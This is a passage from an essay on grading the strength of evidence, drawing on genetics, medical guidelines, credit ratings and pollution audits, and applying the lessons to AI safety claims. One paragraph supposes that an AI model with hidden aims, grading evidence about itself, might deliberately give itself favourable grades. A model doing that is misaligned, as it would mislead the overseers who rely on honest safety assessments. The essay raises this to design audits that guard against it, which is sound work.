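The stars are separate from the class, so an expert panel can give a variant three stars and still call it uncertain. They also don't measure how much independent evidence there is. Two laboratories that read the same paper and reach the same conclusion can earn a variant two stars.

Conflicts are less common in ClinVar than the 2016 test might suggest. Harrison (2016), in *Clinical Laboratories Implement the ACMG/AMP Guidelines to Resolve Differences in Variant Interpretations*, looked at 6,169 variants that at least two of four laboratories had submitted:

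| Comparison | Variants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 5,445 | 88% |
| Uncertain versus benign or likely benign | 508 | 8% |
| Pathogenic or likely pathogenic versus any other class | 216 | 4% |

This count treats "pathogenic" and "likely pathogenic" as the same answer, and does the same with "benign" and "likely benign". Amendola and colleagues counted all five classes separately and chose variants that covered the whole range. So the 88% and the 34% don't contradict each other, but neither is a general agreement rate for variant classification.

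The differences in the last row matter most because they could change a patient's care. The laboratories shared their internal evidence on 104 of those variants, reassessed them under the ACMG/AMP rules, and resolved 78% of the differences. Overall agreement rose only from 88% to 92%, largely because the laboratories had not yet reassessed 492 of the 724 conflicts. Harrison also found that some ClinVar entries no longer matched the laboratory's own view.

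A variant's class can also change over time. Some laboratories divide the uncertain class into low, middle and high. In a study of such laboratories described by CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, fewer than 1% of variants that started as benign or pathogenic later moved. Variants in the high uncertain group moved most often, at 10.2%. Variants that changed class or subclass were 4.3 times as likely to move towards benign as towards pathogenic.

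The drift towards benign could happen even under a perfectly calibrated scheme, so it doesn't by itself show that laboratories were too quick to suspect variants at first. By the formula, a variant needs 3 points to have an even chance of being harmful, so most variants with 0, 1 or 2 points should turn out to be harmless. The stability of the extreme classes is encouraging, and is roughly what GRADE's developers would hope to see for "high" certainty. But a laboratory has less reason to re-examine a variant it considers settled, so some of that stability may be due only to a lack of re-examination.

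A variant's class can also change because the scoring rules change, even if the evidence stays the same. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* rescored 6,606 variants with points instead of the 2015 combinations, and 299 of them (4.5%) changed class. Of 1,773 pathogenic variants, 79 became likely pathogenic and 43 became uncertain. Of 1,463 likely pathogenic variants, 28 became uncertain and 24 became pathogenic. Each recorded grade therefore needs to include the version of the rules that produced it, or a reader could mistake a change in the scoring for new evidence about the variant.

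### Why calibration was possible

Because each point stands for definite odds, researchers can check whether a type of evidence deserves the points it gets. Suppose they collect 1,000 variants known to be harmful and 1,000 known to be harmless, and run a prediction program on all of them:

| Program's score | Harmful variants | Harmless variants | Ratio | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 200 | 10 | 20 | Strong (at least 18.7) |
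| Fairly high | 300 | 60 | 5 | Moderate (at least 4.3) |
| Middling | 250 | 230 | 1.1 | None |
| Low | 250 | 700 | 0.36 | Supporting, benign (at most 0.48) |

A very high score is 20 times as common among harmful variants as among harmless ones, so it should get 4 points rather than the 1 point PP3 gives it. *A New Framework for the Use of Variant Interpretation Tools* describes a calibration of this kind for 14 programs. Most reached the supporting level, and several could provide moderate or strong evidence for a limited number of variants. So the 2015 rules had underrated some software predictions. Asking experts how much they trusted the software could not have established this.

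Laboratory experiments can also provide evidence of different strengths. The study of the heart-rhythm disorder measured how much each variant impaired the function of the SCN5A gene. Depending on the size of the loss, the result counted as anything from strong evidence of harm to moderate evidence against it. The 2015 rules had counted such experiments as strong evidence if they were "well-established". *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion* (Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues, 2019) gives guidance, produced for ClinGen, on how to use them.

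All this depends on knowing the right answers for many variants, and on getting those answers independently of the scores being tested. If experts relied on a program's score when they labelled a variant harmful, that program will look more accurate than it is. Geneticists can often avoid this because other kinds of evidence keep arriving. A variant may turn up in many healthy adults, or studies of families may show that everyone with the disease carries it. Researchers also ask the same question about thousands of variants, using the same types of evidence, so they can test a score on one group and apply it to the next.

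The test of Model A has no comparable data to support it. To work out how much a result of 3 out of 60 should change anyone's mind, evaluators would need results from many models that had attempted the same tasks under the same limits, and whose real hacking ability later became known. A safety reviewer could still give the result 2 points, but those points would not correspond to any measured odds.

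## Curators and language models as graders

Grading also takes people's time. Biomedical databases rely on paid staff, volunteers and expert panels, who often have too little of it. CIViC, the open database of cancer variants, lets anyone submit an evidence item, but a trained editor must accept it. Editors may not approve their own work, and they lose their editing rights if they don't update their conflict-of-interest statement every year. Expert panels set up through ClinGen then combine items into overall classifications.

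Krysiak, Danos and colleagues (2022), in *CIViCdb 2022*, counted 328 contributors but only 32 editors, and the editors had fallen behind:

| | December 2016 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence items | 1,703 | 9,127 |
| Accepted by an editor | 1,678 (99%) | 4,022 (44%) |

Editors accepted 161 items in the first seven and a half months of 2022. At that pace they would need about 20 years to review the other 5,105, assuming they had not already rejected any. *OncoCITE*, a project to automate the work, reports that the database has since grown to 11,312 items, with long delays in updating them.

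CIViC's *Prioritizing Curation Effort* lists small curation tasks that should take under three minutes. Judging the quality of a study takes people much longer. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) timed reviewers and a language model as they applied RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for rating the risk of bias in a trial. The reviewers took 31.5 minutes per trial on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1.9.

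### Checking claims against papers

A language model could check that a record matches its source, or it could grade the evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of the first task, built from CIViC. The model receives a claim and passages from its source paper, then decides whether the passages support the claim, refute it or don't settle it. Human experts agreed on 78% of such judgements, with a kappa of 0.65.

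GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Gemini 2.5 scored 72% without special training. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, reached 89% after Reisle and colleagues trained it on similar examples. But more than half of the test claims were artificial, some of them made by replacing a disease with a broader or narrower one. The training may partly have taught the model to recognise how the researchers deliberately introduced errors.

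The more useful result comes from real entries. Reisle and colleagues ran the trained model on CIViC and had people check a random sample of 90 entries:

| | Entries | Entries with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 14 | 4 (29%) |
| Not flagged | 76 | 3 (4%) |

Editors who reviewed only the flagged entries would do 16% of the work and find four of the seven errors, or 57%. Seven errors are too few for a precise estimate, so the true share found could plausibly be from 25% to 84%.

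A model can label evidence correctly and still explain it wrongly. Experts found major errors in 14% of GPT-4.1's explanations, including a false claim that a paper had tested ibuprofen. *CGBench* (2025), which tested models on ClinGen's evidence, also found that the models often misread results even when they classified the evidence correctly.

### Rating the risk of bias

Grading is harder to test because people disagree about the right answer. *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' ratings with published human ratings of 200 trials. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-o3's ratings with those of a new panel and the original reviewers. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies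 in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026) used observational studies of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

| Study | Sample | Models | Kappa, model and people | Kappa between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyrhi and colleagues | 100 trials, older Cochrane tool | ChatGPT o3, DeepSeek v3, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok 3 | 0.27 to 0.39 | – |
| Nyrhi and colleagues | 100 trials, RoB 2 | The same four | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.15 to 0.20 in earlier research |
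| Gandhi and colleagues | 50 trials, RoB 2 | ChatGPT-o3 | 0.23 with the panel, 0.14 with the original authors | 0.36 between the panel and the authors |
| Adam and colleagues | 128 observational studies | GPT-5-mini, Gemini-3 | 0.20 and 0.16 | 0.14 |

The two reviewers gave identical ratings 81% of the time, while GPT-5-mini matched the human consensus only 64.5% of the time, even though the last row makes GPT-5-mini look better than people. Kappa is low for both the reviewers and GPT-5-mini because the consensus was "low risk" for 924 of 1,007 ratings. A program that always answered "low" would have matched the consensus 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

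The best result in Huang and colleagues has the same problem. In one set of 20 trials, Claude's overall ratings matched the reviewers' 70% of the time. When Claude answered only RoB 2's detailed questions and a fixed algorithm turned its answers into a rating, the match rose to 90%. But the reviewers had rated all 20 trials high risk, so a program that always printed "high" would have scored 100%. A fixed algorithm is still sensible, because a reader can see which answer produced the rating.

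The models in these studies were usually stricter than people. ChatGPT-o3 rated 34% of Gandhi's trials high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original authors. GPT-5-mini was stricter than the human consensus in 33% of its ratings and more lenient in 3%. It isn't clear who was right, since the original authors may have been too generous. In *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies*, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more lenient, giving higher scores than people did.

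All of these models are weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and newer models may do better. However, no grader can score well against inconsistent human ratings.

### Automating GRADE

*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) tested a semi-automated tool called URSE on 115 Cochrane reviews. URSE applies an adapted version of GRADE to a whole body of evidence. It gave the same grade as human graders in 63.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.44. Hartling's two experienced graders reached the same kappa when grading evidence on lung infections in infants.

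The tool was 97% accurate on imprecision but only 73% on risk of bias. It rates imprecision by the number of participants, which is easy to count but doesn't reflect the threshold in the claim. The paper advises against full automation because GRADE depends on judgement and context. The GRADE Working Group is developing its own tool, GRADErater, and *AI enabled GRADE* (2026) lists human oversight among its principles.

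### Evidence strength inside 22 models

A model's internal representations might encode how well supported a claim is even when the model gives the wrong grade. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tests this on 22 models whose internal computations anyone can inspect. The models range from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, and some are specialised for medicine or reasoning.

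The study used 45,134 short clinical claims from six public sources, of which 20,611 had a grade from high to very low. The experiment had four steps:

1. A model reads a claim, and software records its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the end of the claim.
2. An estimator learns from 14,425 graded claims which activations go with which grade. It is a logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and the model itself doesn't change.
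3. The estimator gives each of 3,093 new claims a probability for every grade.
4. Separately, the model answers a prompt that asks for the grade, first with no examples and then with eight.

The estimator's probabilities also combine into a single score. Suppose the grades count from 1 for very low to 4 for high, and the estimator gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1:

score = (1 × 0.1) + (2 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.3) + (4 × 0.1) = 2.4

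These were the median results for models that gave usable answers:

| | Estimator | Stated grade, no examples | Stated grade, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 22% | 22% |
| Correlation with the assigned grade | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

Guessing at random among four grades would be right 25% of the time, so the stated grades were no better than chance. But the accuracy figures overstate how well the estimator did. The correct answer was "low" for 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims, so a program that always answered "low" would have scored 48.5%, slightly more than the estimator. The estimator had also learned how common each grade was, information that was unavailable to the models. The correlations are a fairer comparison, and the estimator still did clearly better on them.

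Tayebi Arasteh then ran several controls to find out what the estimator was detecting. Most of them use AUROC, a score where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The estimator's median was 71.8.

- **Vocabulary.** A classifier that only counted words and strings of letters scored 78.9, and adding the activations to it didn't help for any of the 22 models.
- **Length and hedging.** The estimator beat a classifier based on claim length, hedging and rare words by 11 points, so it was detecting more than those.
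- **Other grading systems.** When the estimator learned from two grading systems and faced a third, it scored 52, which is about chance.
- **Truth.** In a set of claims where grade and truth were unrelated, the pattern of activations that tracked the grade predicted truth no better than chance.
- **Intervention.** Pushing the activations towards a higher or lower grade changed the certainty that models expressed no more than a random push did.

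Tayebi Arasteh concludes that people should get the strength of evidence from the activations or the text, not from the model's stated grade. The warning about stated grades is reasonable for these models. But the estimator mostly picked up vocabulary, and counting words worked better, so the gap between its results and the stated grades doesn't show that the models represented the strength of the evidence and failed to report it.

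The answer key is also questionable. Trialstreamer, a database compiled by software from reports of randomised trials, supplied 96% of the graded claims. Its trials have an automatic risk-of-bias score, and Tayebi Arasteh labelled the top band "moderate", the middle band "low" and the bottom band "very low". Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at "high". The models were also given only the claim, not the trial behind it. A model could therefore have done badly even if it could apply GRADE perfectly. The study is a good reason not to ask a model to grade a claim from its wording alone, but it is weak evidence of how well a model would grade with the full evidence and GRADE's instructions.

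### Cheap grades and shared errors

The main argument for automation is cost. Adam and colleagues estimate that a risk-of-bias assessment costs about $0.25 per paper with GPT-5-mini and about one cent with Gemini-3 Flash, although in their main test two people had already picked out the relevant passages. At such prices, a developer or regulator could grade every claim in a system card, then regrade them all whenever somebody withdrew a dataset or released a new model version. Human graders couldn't keep up with that much work. Even mediocre grades might help, because most safety claims now have none.

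One objection is that models share errors. All four of Nyrhi's models were stricter than people on RoB 2 and failed to find publicly available trial protocols. Suppose two graders each miss 20% of bad claims. Only 4% will get past both if their errors are unrelated, but the full 20% will if they miss the same claims. Running the same model repeatedly doesn't solve this. Adam and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini five times on each item, and taking the majority answer barely improved its agreement with people.

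Grades can also depend on whether the prompt includes examples. In Tayebi Arasteh's study, models given no examples were 51 percentage points less accurate than the estimator on "high" claims, while models given eight examples were 20 points more accurate. On "moderate" claims, adding the examples took the models from 14 points more accurate than the estimator to 25 points less accurate. Only 77 claims were "high", but swings this large suggest that the models were favouring particular labels rather than weighing evidence.

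A grader that responds to vocabulary also gives authors a reason to choose words that raise their grade. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) found that models agreed perfectly with people on the formatting items of a reporting checklist but less well on complex items about methods, probably because the models relied on surface information. A developer with access to the grader could keep rewording its report on Model A until the grade rose, without running another test.

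In AI safety, unlike in medicine, the grader may also be the subject of the evidence. If Model A grades evidence about itself, the developer is trusting the model on the point in question. A model with hidden aims might deliberately give itself favourable grades, and an honest one might overlook its own weaknesses. Another company's model would be a better choice, though it could have learned from much of the same data. The same concern arises when language models label interpretability findings or estimate confidence in a safety case.

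### Auditing a model's grades

CIViC keeps people responsible for every entry. Its *AI Editorial Policies* (December 2025) allow contributors to use AI to draft a summary of a paper they have read, and editors to use it to flag problems. Contributors may not submit interpretations that come from AI alone, or upload AI content in bulk without approval. A human editor makes every final decision. This should protect quality, but it doesn't remove the bottleneck, which was a shortage of editors.

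A random audit lets a few people check a large number of grades. They grade a random sample of claims without seeing the model's grades, then compare the two sets. The sample has to include claims the model graded as sound, or the audit can't find the errors it missed. In Reisle's sample, 3 of the 76 unflagged entries had errors, so the true error rate among unflagged entries could plausibly be from 1% to 11%.

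Narrowing that range takes a lot of work. If auditors check n claims and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below 1%, they would need to check 300 claims without finding an error. At half an hour each, that is 150 hours. A safety case may depend on just a few claims, and people should check all of those whatever the sample shows.

Auditors could start with the grades that the model is least sure about. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues tested this approach on models that graded students' answers (*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, 2026). Asking a model how confident it was gave better-calibrated estimates than checking whether it repeated the same grade, and used a fifth as much compute. But the best-calibrated model was more confident in a correct grade than in an incorrect one only about 67% of the time, so auditors would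 miss many wrong grades if they didn't also check a random sample.

An auditor could also plant errors in the grader's normal work and count how many it catches. Reisle and colleagues created false claims by altering true ones, and an auditor could do the same. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so this check is better at identifying bad graders than at confirming that a grader is good.

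Outsiders can weigh these checks only if developers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for developers to state whether they validated an automated grader against people or another automated grader, and how well the two agreed. Comparing two automated graders may not reveal errors that both make.

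## Grade inflation and how it arises

Grade inflation is a rise in grades without a matching rise in the support behind them. It can happen over years, as graders gradually relax a standard, or in a single step, when one document repeats another's claim without its caveats. Comparing one grader with another can catch individual mistakes, but it can't show whether all the graders have become more generous.

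Other changes are easy to confuse with it:

| | Grades | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Grade inflation | Rise | Stays the same, falls, or rises by less |
| Real improvement | Rise | Rises to match |
| Honest error | Some too high, others too low | No change |
| Stale grades | Stay the same | Falls, for instance because a new study contradicts the claim |

A rise in the share of "high" grades can come from grade inflation or from better research, and the grades alone don't show which. Suppose graders rate 20 of 100 claims "high" in 2020 and 40 of 100 in 2025. If later work contradicts 2 of the 20 claims from 2020 and 4 of the 40 from 2025, the failure rate is 10% both times and the improvement looks real. If it contradicts 12 of the 40 instead, the failure rate has tripled, and a "high" grade is less reliable than it was in 2020.

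The later work provides a measure of the truth that the graders don't control. Much of the best evidence on inflated grades therefore comes from outside medicine, where researchers could check grades against bond defaults, well-studied proteins or repeat measurements of factory pollution.

### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

GRADE guidance warns panels against making strong recommendations when certainty is low or very low, but panels often do. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) examined 202 recommendations in eight Irish national guidelines. Of the 151 strong recommendations, 96 (64%) had low or very low certainty evidence or no studies behind them. Researchers call such recommendations discordant. The paper cites lower shares elsewhere: just over half of strong recommendations from the World Health Organization (Alexander and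 colleagues, 2014), 47% from the Infectious Diseases Society of America, and 12% in the electronic textbook UpToDate.

The Irish figures follow an odd pattern:

| Certainty of the evidence | Strong | Conditional | Share strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24 | 1 | 96% |
| Moderate | 31 | 11 | 74% |
| Low | 18 | 29 | 38% |
| Very low | 60 | 7 | 90% |
| No studies | 18 | 3 | 86% |

Panels made strong recommendations more than twice as often on very low certainty evidence as on low certainty evidence, whereas the last column would fall steadily if strength followed certainty. This is probably partly because half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, where good evidence is scarce and doctors still have to act.

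The GRADE Working Group accepts five situations in which a strong recommendation on weak evidence can be justified:

| Situation | Recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The condition is life-threatening, and weak evidence suggests a benefit | For the treatment | Oseltamivir for avian flu, based on evidence from seasonal flu |
| Weak evidence suggests two options work equally well, and good evidence shows one is safer or cheaper | For the safer or cheaper one | Clearing a stomach infection instead of giving radiotherapy for an early lymphoma |
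| The benefit is uncertain, but the harm is well established | Against | Azathioprine with prednisone for scarring of the lungs |
| Good evidence shows equal benefits, and weak evidence suggests one option is harmful | Against the possibly harmful one | Some newer blood thinners in pregnancy |
| The benefit is modest, and weak evidence suggests a catastrophic harm | Against | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

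Chong and colleagues judged that about seven in ten of the 78 discordant recommendations with at least some evidence fitted one of these situations, usually the life-threatening one. Most of the others were about local procedure, such as which organisation should be responsible for a task. But none of the guidelines had cited an exception. Chong and colleagues supplied the justifications afterwards, and the fact that an exception fits does not show that the panel relied on it.

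Panels can give their reasons when they make a recommendation, as *Metformin in the management of antipsychotic-induced weight gain in adults with psychosis* does for its strong recommendations. The panel believed that almost all patients would care more about limiting weight gain than about extra pills, stomach upsets and a very small added risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Readers who disagree can see which judgement to challenge.

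A count of discordant recommendations therefore includes some that are justified. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* classified as appropriate 91 of the 104 discordant recommendations in guidelines that used GRADE, but only 19 of the 504 in guidelines on traditional Chinese medicine.

Inflation starts when someone repeats "strongly recommended" and drops "very low certainty". When the two ratings are reported together, even an unjustified strong recommendation doesn't inflate the certainty grade. Panels also have a reason to prefer the stronger label. Chong and colleagues cite research in which panel members worried that users would ignore conditional recommendations, and health authorities did adopt WHO's strong recommendations more often.

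The gap is wide in the United States too. *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* covers 7,582 recommendations that 23 medical societies issued from 2019 to 2023. The societies rated 2,303 recommendations as strong, but rated the evidence as strong for only 768. At least 1,535 of the strong recommendations, or two-thirds, therefore had less than strong evidence. Some of these had moderate evidence, which is acceptable under GRADE.

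### Repetition that looks like support

A claim can also gain authority because many papers repeat it. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one claim through 242 papers. The claim is that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and are injured by it.

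Ten papers had the most relevant original data. Four supported the claim, all from one laboratory, and two of these probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them. The other seven had five affected fibres or fewer, in samples that typically contain thousands. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten.

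The laboratory's reputation doesn't explain the difference, because the same laboratory also produced two of the neglected papers. Its own researchers left one of the two uncited, although they cited other original data on the protein 104 times.

Greenberg then counted citation paths. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B. From 1996 to 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold and supportive paths 777-fold, to 220,553. Paths multiply quickly in any growing network, so the 777-fold figure exaggerates the growth. The more revealing finding is that 95% of the paths ran through four review papers by one research group, none of which contained new data on the claim.

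The wording became more certain as papers cited one another. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations for this point about timing, nine led to papers that didn't mention it. Greenberg also obtained nine successful grant proposals that relied on the claim, and found distorted citations in eight.

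He tested the citations and not the biology, so his study doesn't show that the claim is false. It also covers only one claim, but other researchers have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 72 studies on removing bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. In that network, a paper that questioned the operation received just two citations.

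Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, used the method on 3,693 documents to trace the claims that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of the fresh water people withdraw. Between 60% and 80% of citation paths ended in documents that had no supporting data or didn't contain the figure. The researchers recalculated both figures from available data and got ranges of 18–50% for crops and 45–90% for water. The familiar figures fall inside these ranges, so a claim that spreads by repetition can still be roughly right.

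Citations turned a hedged statement into a definite one in 9% of the paths and did the reverse in about 8%, which looks more like carelessness than steady inflation. Puy and colleagues also found that many of the documents cite a United Nations database that has carried forward the same values for irrigated grain since 1995.

An evidence unit could limit this problem by linking each claim to data instead of to an opinion in another paper. A grader would see that all the supportive myositis data came from one laboratory and that four influential reviews added no data. Clark and colleagues proposed citing individual claims partly in response to Greenberg's work, but they didn't test whether doing so reduces distortion.

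### Labels copied without their evidence

Databases copy claims much faster than authors do. Researchers rarely test what a newly sequenced protein does. Software usually finds a similar protein in a database and copies its label, so one wrong label can spread to hundreds of proteins.

Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured the result for 37 families of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. They chose families for which experiments had already established which parts of the protein matter. They then checked 7,255 labelled sequences in four steps:

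1. Does the sequence match the broad group, or superfamily, that the label implies?
2. Does it match the specific family?
3. Does it contain the parts that the reaction requires?
4. Is the match to the family close enough?

A sequence that failed any step counted as mislabelled. In the three databases that relied mainly on software, average error rates ranged from about 5% to 63% across the six superfamilies. In Swiss-Prot, where human curators check the labels, the rate was close to zero for most families. Schnoes and colleagues also checked the method against 27 proteins that other researchers had since studied in the laboratory, and found it had been right about 26 of them.

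Labeling errors became more common over time. Almost none of the labels submitted to the largest database in 1993 were wrong, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. Some mistakes had clearly spread. One protein was labeled as the enzyme mandelate racemase but almost certainly had a different function, and 11 very similar proteins had the same wrong label.

In 85% of the errors, the label was more specific than the evidence allowed. Typically, the sequence clearly belonged to a superfamily, but the label named one exact reaction. A failed hacking test becomes a general statement about what a model can't do in much the same way. Schnoes and colleagues examined only sequences with a specific label, so they couldn't have found labels that were too vague, and the 85% figure doesn't show that overly specific labels are far more common. They also ignored words such as "predicted" and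 "likely", so some of the labels they counted as errors were openly tentative. They think these families may be harder to label than most.

Later laboratory work suggests that mislabeling wasn't confined to the enzymes studied earlier. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* reports tests of 122 proteins from another class of enzymes. The researchers inferred that at least 78% of the sequences in that class may have the wrong label, though most of that figure comes from comparing sequences rather than testing proteins directly.

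Wrong labels also persist. Schnoes and colleagues went back to 111 of the mislabelled sequences and found that 96% still had the same label. The database keeps an archive of what researchers submit, so only the original submitter can correct an entry.

### When the graded party chooses the grader

Credit ratings are the best-known case of grades that went wrong on a large scale. A rating is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to default, on a scale from AAA at the top to D for a borrower that has already defaulted. Investors use ratings for free, while the companies that issue the debt choose the agency and pay it. Those companies want high ratings, which let them borrow more cheaply.

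Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks sold many collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of debts divided into slices, with the safest slice paid first. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and compared one agency's ratings with the output of its own statistical model. On average, the agency's AAA-rated slice was 12.1 percentage points larger than the model allowed, and 84% of the agency's adjustments were upwards.

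The adjustments were largest where the model was most pessimistic:

| CDOs | AAA share according to the model | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the lowest model results | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Fifth with the highest model results | 85.3% | About 0 | 85.3% |

CDOs with larger adjustments suffered worse downgrades later. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that analysts were correcting the most extreme results of an unreliable model, because good corrections would have produced the opposite pattern. Insurance and the managers' experience didn't explain the adjustments either. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA slices would have earned BBB on average under the agency's own model and default standards.

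Downgrades are an imperfect check on the original ratings, because rating agencies decide on both. The study also can't isolate the effect of payment, since it has no comparison group of CDOs whose investors paid for the rating.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares corporate bond ratings with actual defaults in the years when a third agency, Fitch, was taking business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In industries where Fitch had gained more of the market, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted default less well. Companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with good ones where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. This ratio is a better check on ratings than the number of defaults, which rises in any recession.

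Researchers disagree about whether competition caused the change. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after accounting for hidden differences between industries. The effect may also depend on which newcomer gains business. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, the older agencies' ratings of governments rose after Fitch gained business but fell after another agency, DBRS, did.

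A randomised experiment gives much firmer evidence about payment and choice. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system and left the others under the old one:

| | Old system | New system |
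|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Checks | None | Independent engineers repeated 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | Yes, in the second year |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more accurate under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people.

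The experiment tested several changes together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. The higher fee alone may have mattered a great deal. A full audit cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably skipped some tests at the old price.

These results carry over to AI safety only in part. Evaluators have a similar incentive to inflate grades when the developer selects them and wants a favourable result. But an engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again within days, and bond ratings can be checked against thousands of eventual defaults and repayments. Claims about catastrophic risk have no comparable check, so inflated grades could go unnoticed for longer. How developers should choose and pay evaluators is a question for outside oversight.

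### When passing becomes the aim

A grade can rise because someone has learned what the grader looks for. Griffin and Tang note that the designers of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) had free access to the agencies' rating software. They could work out the probable rating in advance and change the design until it passed. This let them exploit any weakness in the rating model, even if everyone applied it honestly.

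Results that cluster just inside a limit are a warning sign. In Gujarat, auditors working under the old system placed nearly three-quarters of factories just below the limit for particles, but only 19% were there when measured again. A regulator could look for the same clustering in AI evaluations, such as many models scoring slightly below a threshold that would trigger stricter safeguards. Clustering doesn't prove cheating, because a developer might have improved a model just enough to comply.

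Medical journals tried to prevent selective reporting with checklists and by requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Compliance has often been superficial. The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre, checked 67 trials in five leading journals that had all endorsed CONSORT, the main checklist for trials. Only nine correctly reported the outcomes their researchers had specified in advance. A journal's endorsement of a standard therefore doesn't guarantee compliance, though we can't tell from these results whether the researchers were trying to game it.

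Registration was still useful because it gave the project something to compare the papers with. Similarly, the US regulator's records exposed the antidepressant trials that companies had misreported.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

| Remedy | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|
| Separate the grader from the author | A randomised experiment, as part of a package |
| Re-grade a random sample | The same experiment |
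| Publish the reasons for each part of a grade | Indirect |
| Give grades an expiry date | Apparently untested |
| Lower grades automatically after certain events | Apparently untested |

Separation requires a grader who does not depend for work on the party being graded. The Gujarat auditors were outsiders, but they depended on the factories for work. For Model A, a body other than the developer would have to choose the grader and set the fee.

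**Random re-grading** discourages inflation even when the sample is small. If checkers repeat 20% of grades at random, there is a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance that they will check at least one of a grader's ten inflated grades. Re-grading can also distinguish inflation from honest error. Suppose checkers who haven't seen the original grades assess 100 claims and disagree on 26. If the original graders were making honest mistakes, about half of those 26 new grades should be lower. If 22 are lower and 4 are higher, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

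Checking grades won't reveal inflation if the checkers have become generous too. An auditor could detect this by hiding some old claims, each with its original evidence, among the new ones. If today's graders give the old claims higher grades than graders did five years ago, the standard has slipped, because the evidence hasn't changed.

Checks also need consequences. In a separate part of the Gujarat project, Duflo and colleagues raised the number of government inspections at some factories from about two a year to four. Inspectors cited more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution didn't fall significantly. Duflo and colleagues suggest that the threat of punishment was still too remote.

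GRADE's defenders point out that publishing the reasons for a grade lets readers dispute a particular judgement. Mustafa's study supports grading in structured steps, but it didn't test whether publishing the reasons makes graders less generous. Only four of the eight Irish guidelines came with a completed form explaining how the panel got from the evidence to its recommendations.

Expiry dates deal with stale grades more than inflated ones. A finding about a gene could have a much later expiry date than one about a single version of a model.

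Automatic triggers could lower a grade when someone withdraws a dataset or a new study contradicts the claim. They depend on complete provenance links and on someone having the authority to change the record, which the protein archive lacked. Marking a grade as "under review" may be safer than lowering it by a fixed amount, since some claims may depend on a dataset far more than others. A change in the scoring rules, like the one that moved some genetic variants to a new class, should also prompt a review.

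Schnoes and colleagues recommend human curation and labels no more specific than the evidence supports. Swiss-Prot's low error rate is encouraging, but it isn't a controlled test, because Swiss-Prot contains a disproportionate number of well-studied proteins, which are easier to label correctly.

### When nearly everything is graded low

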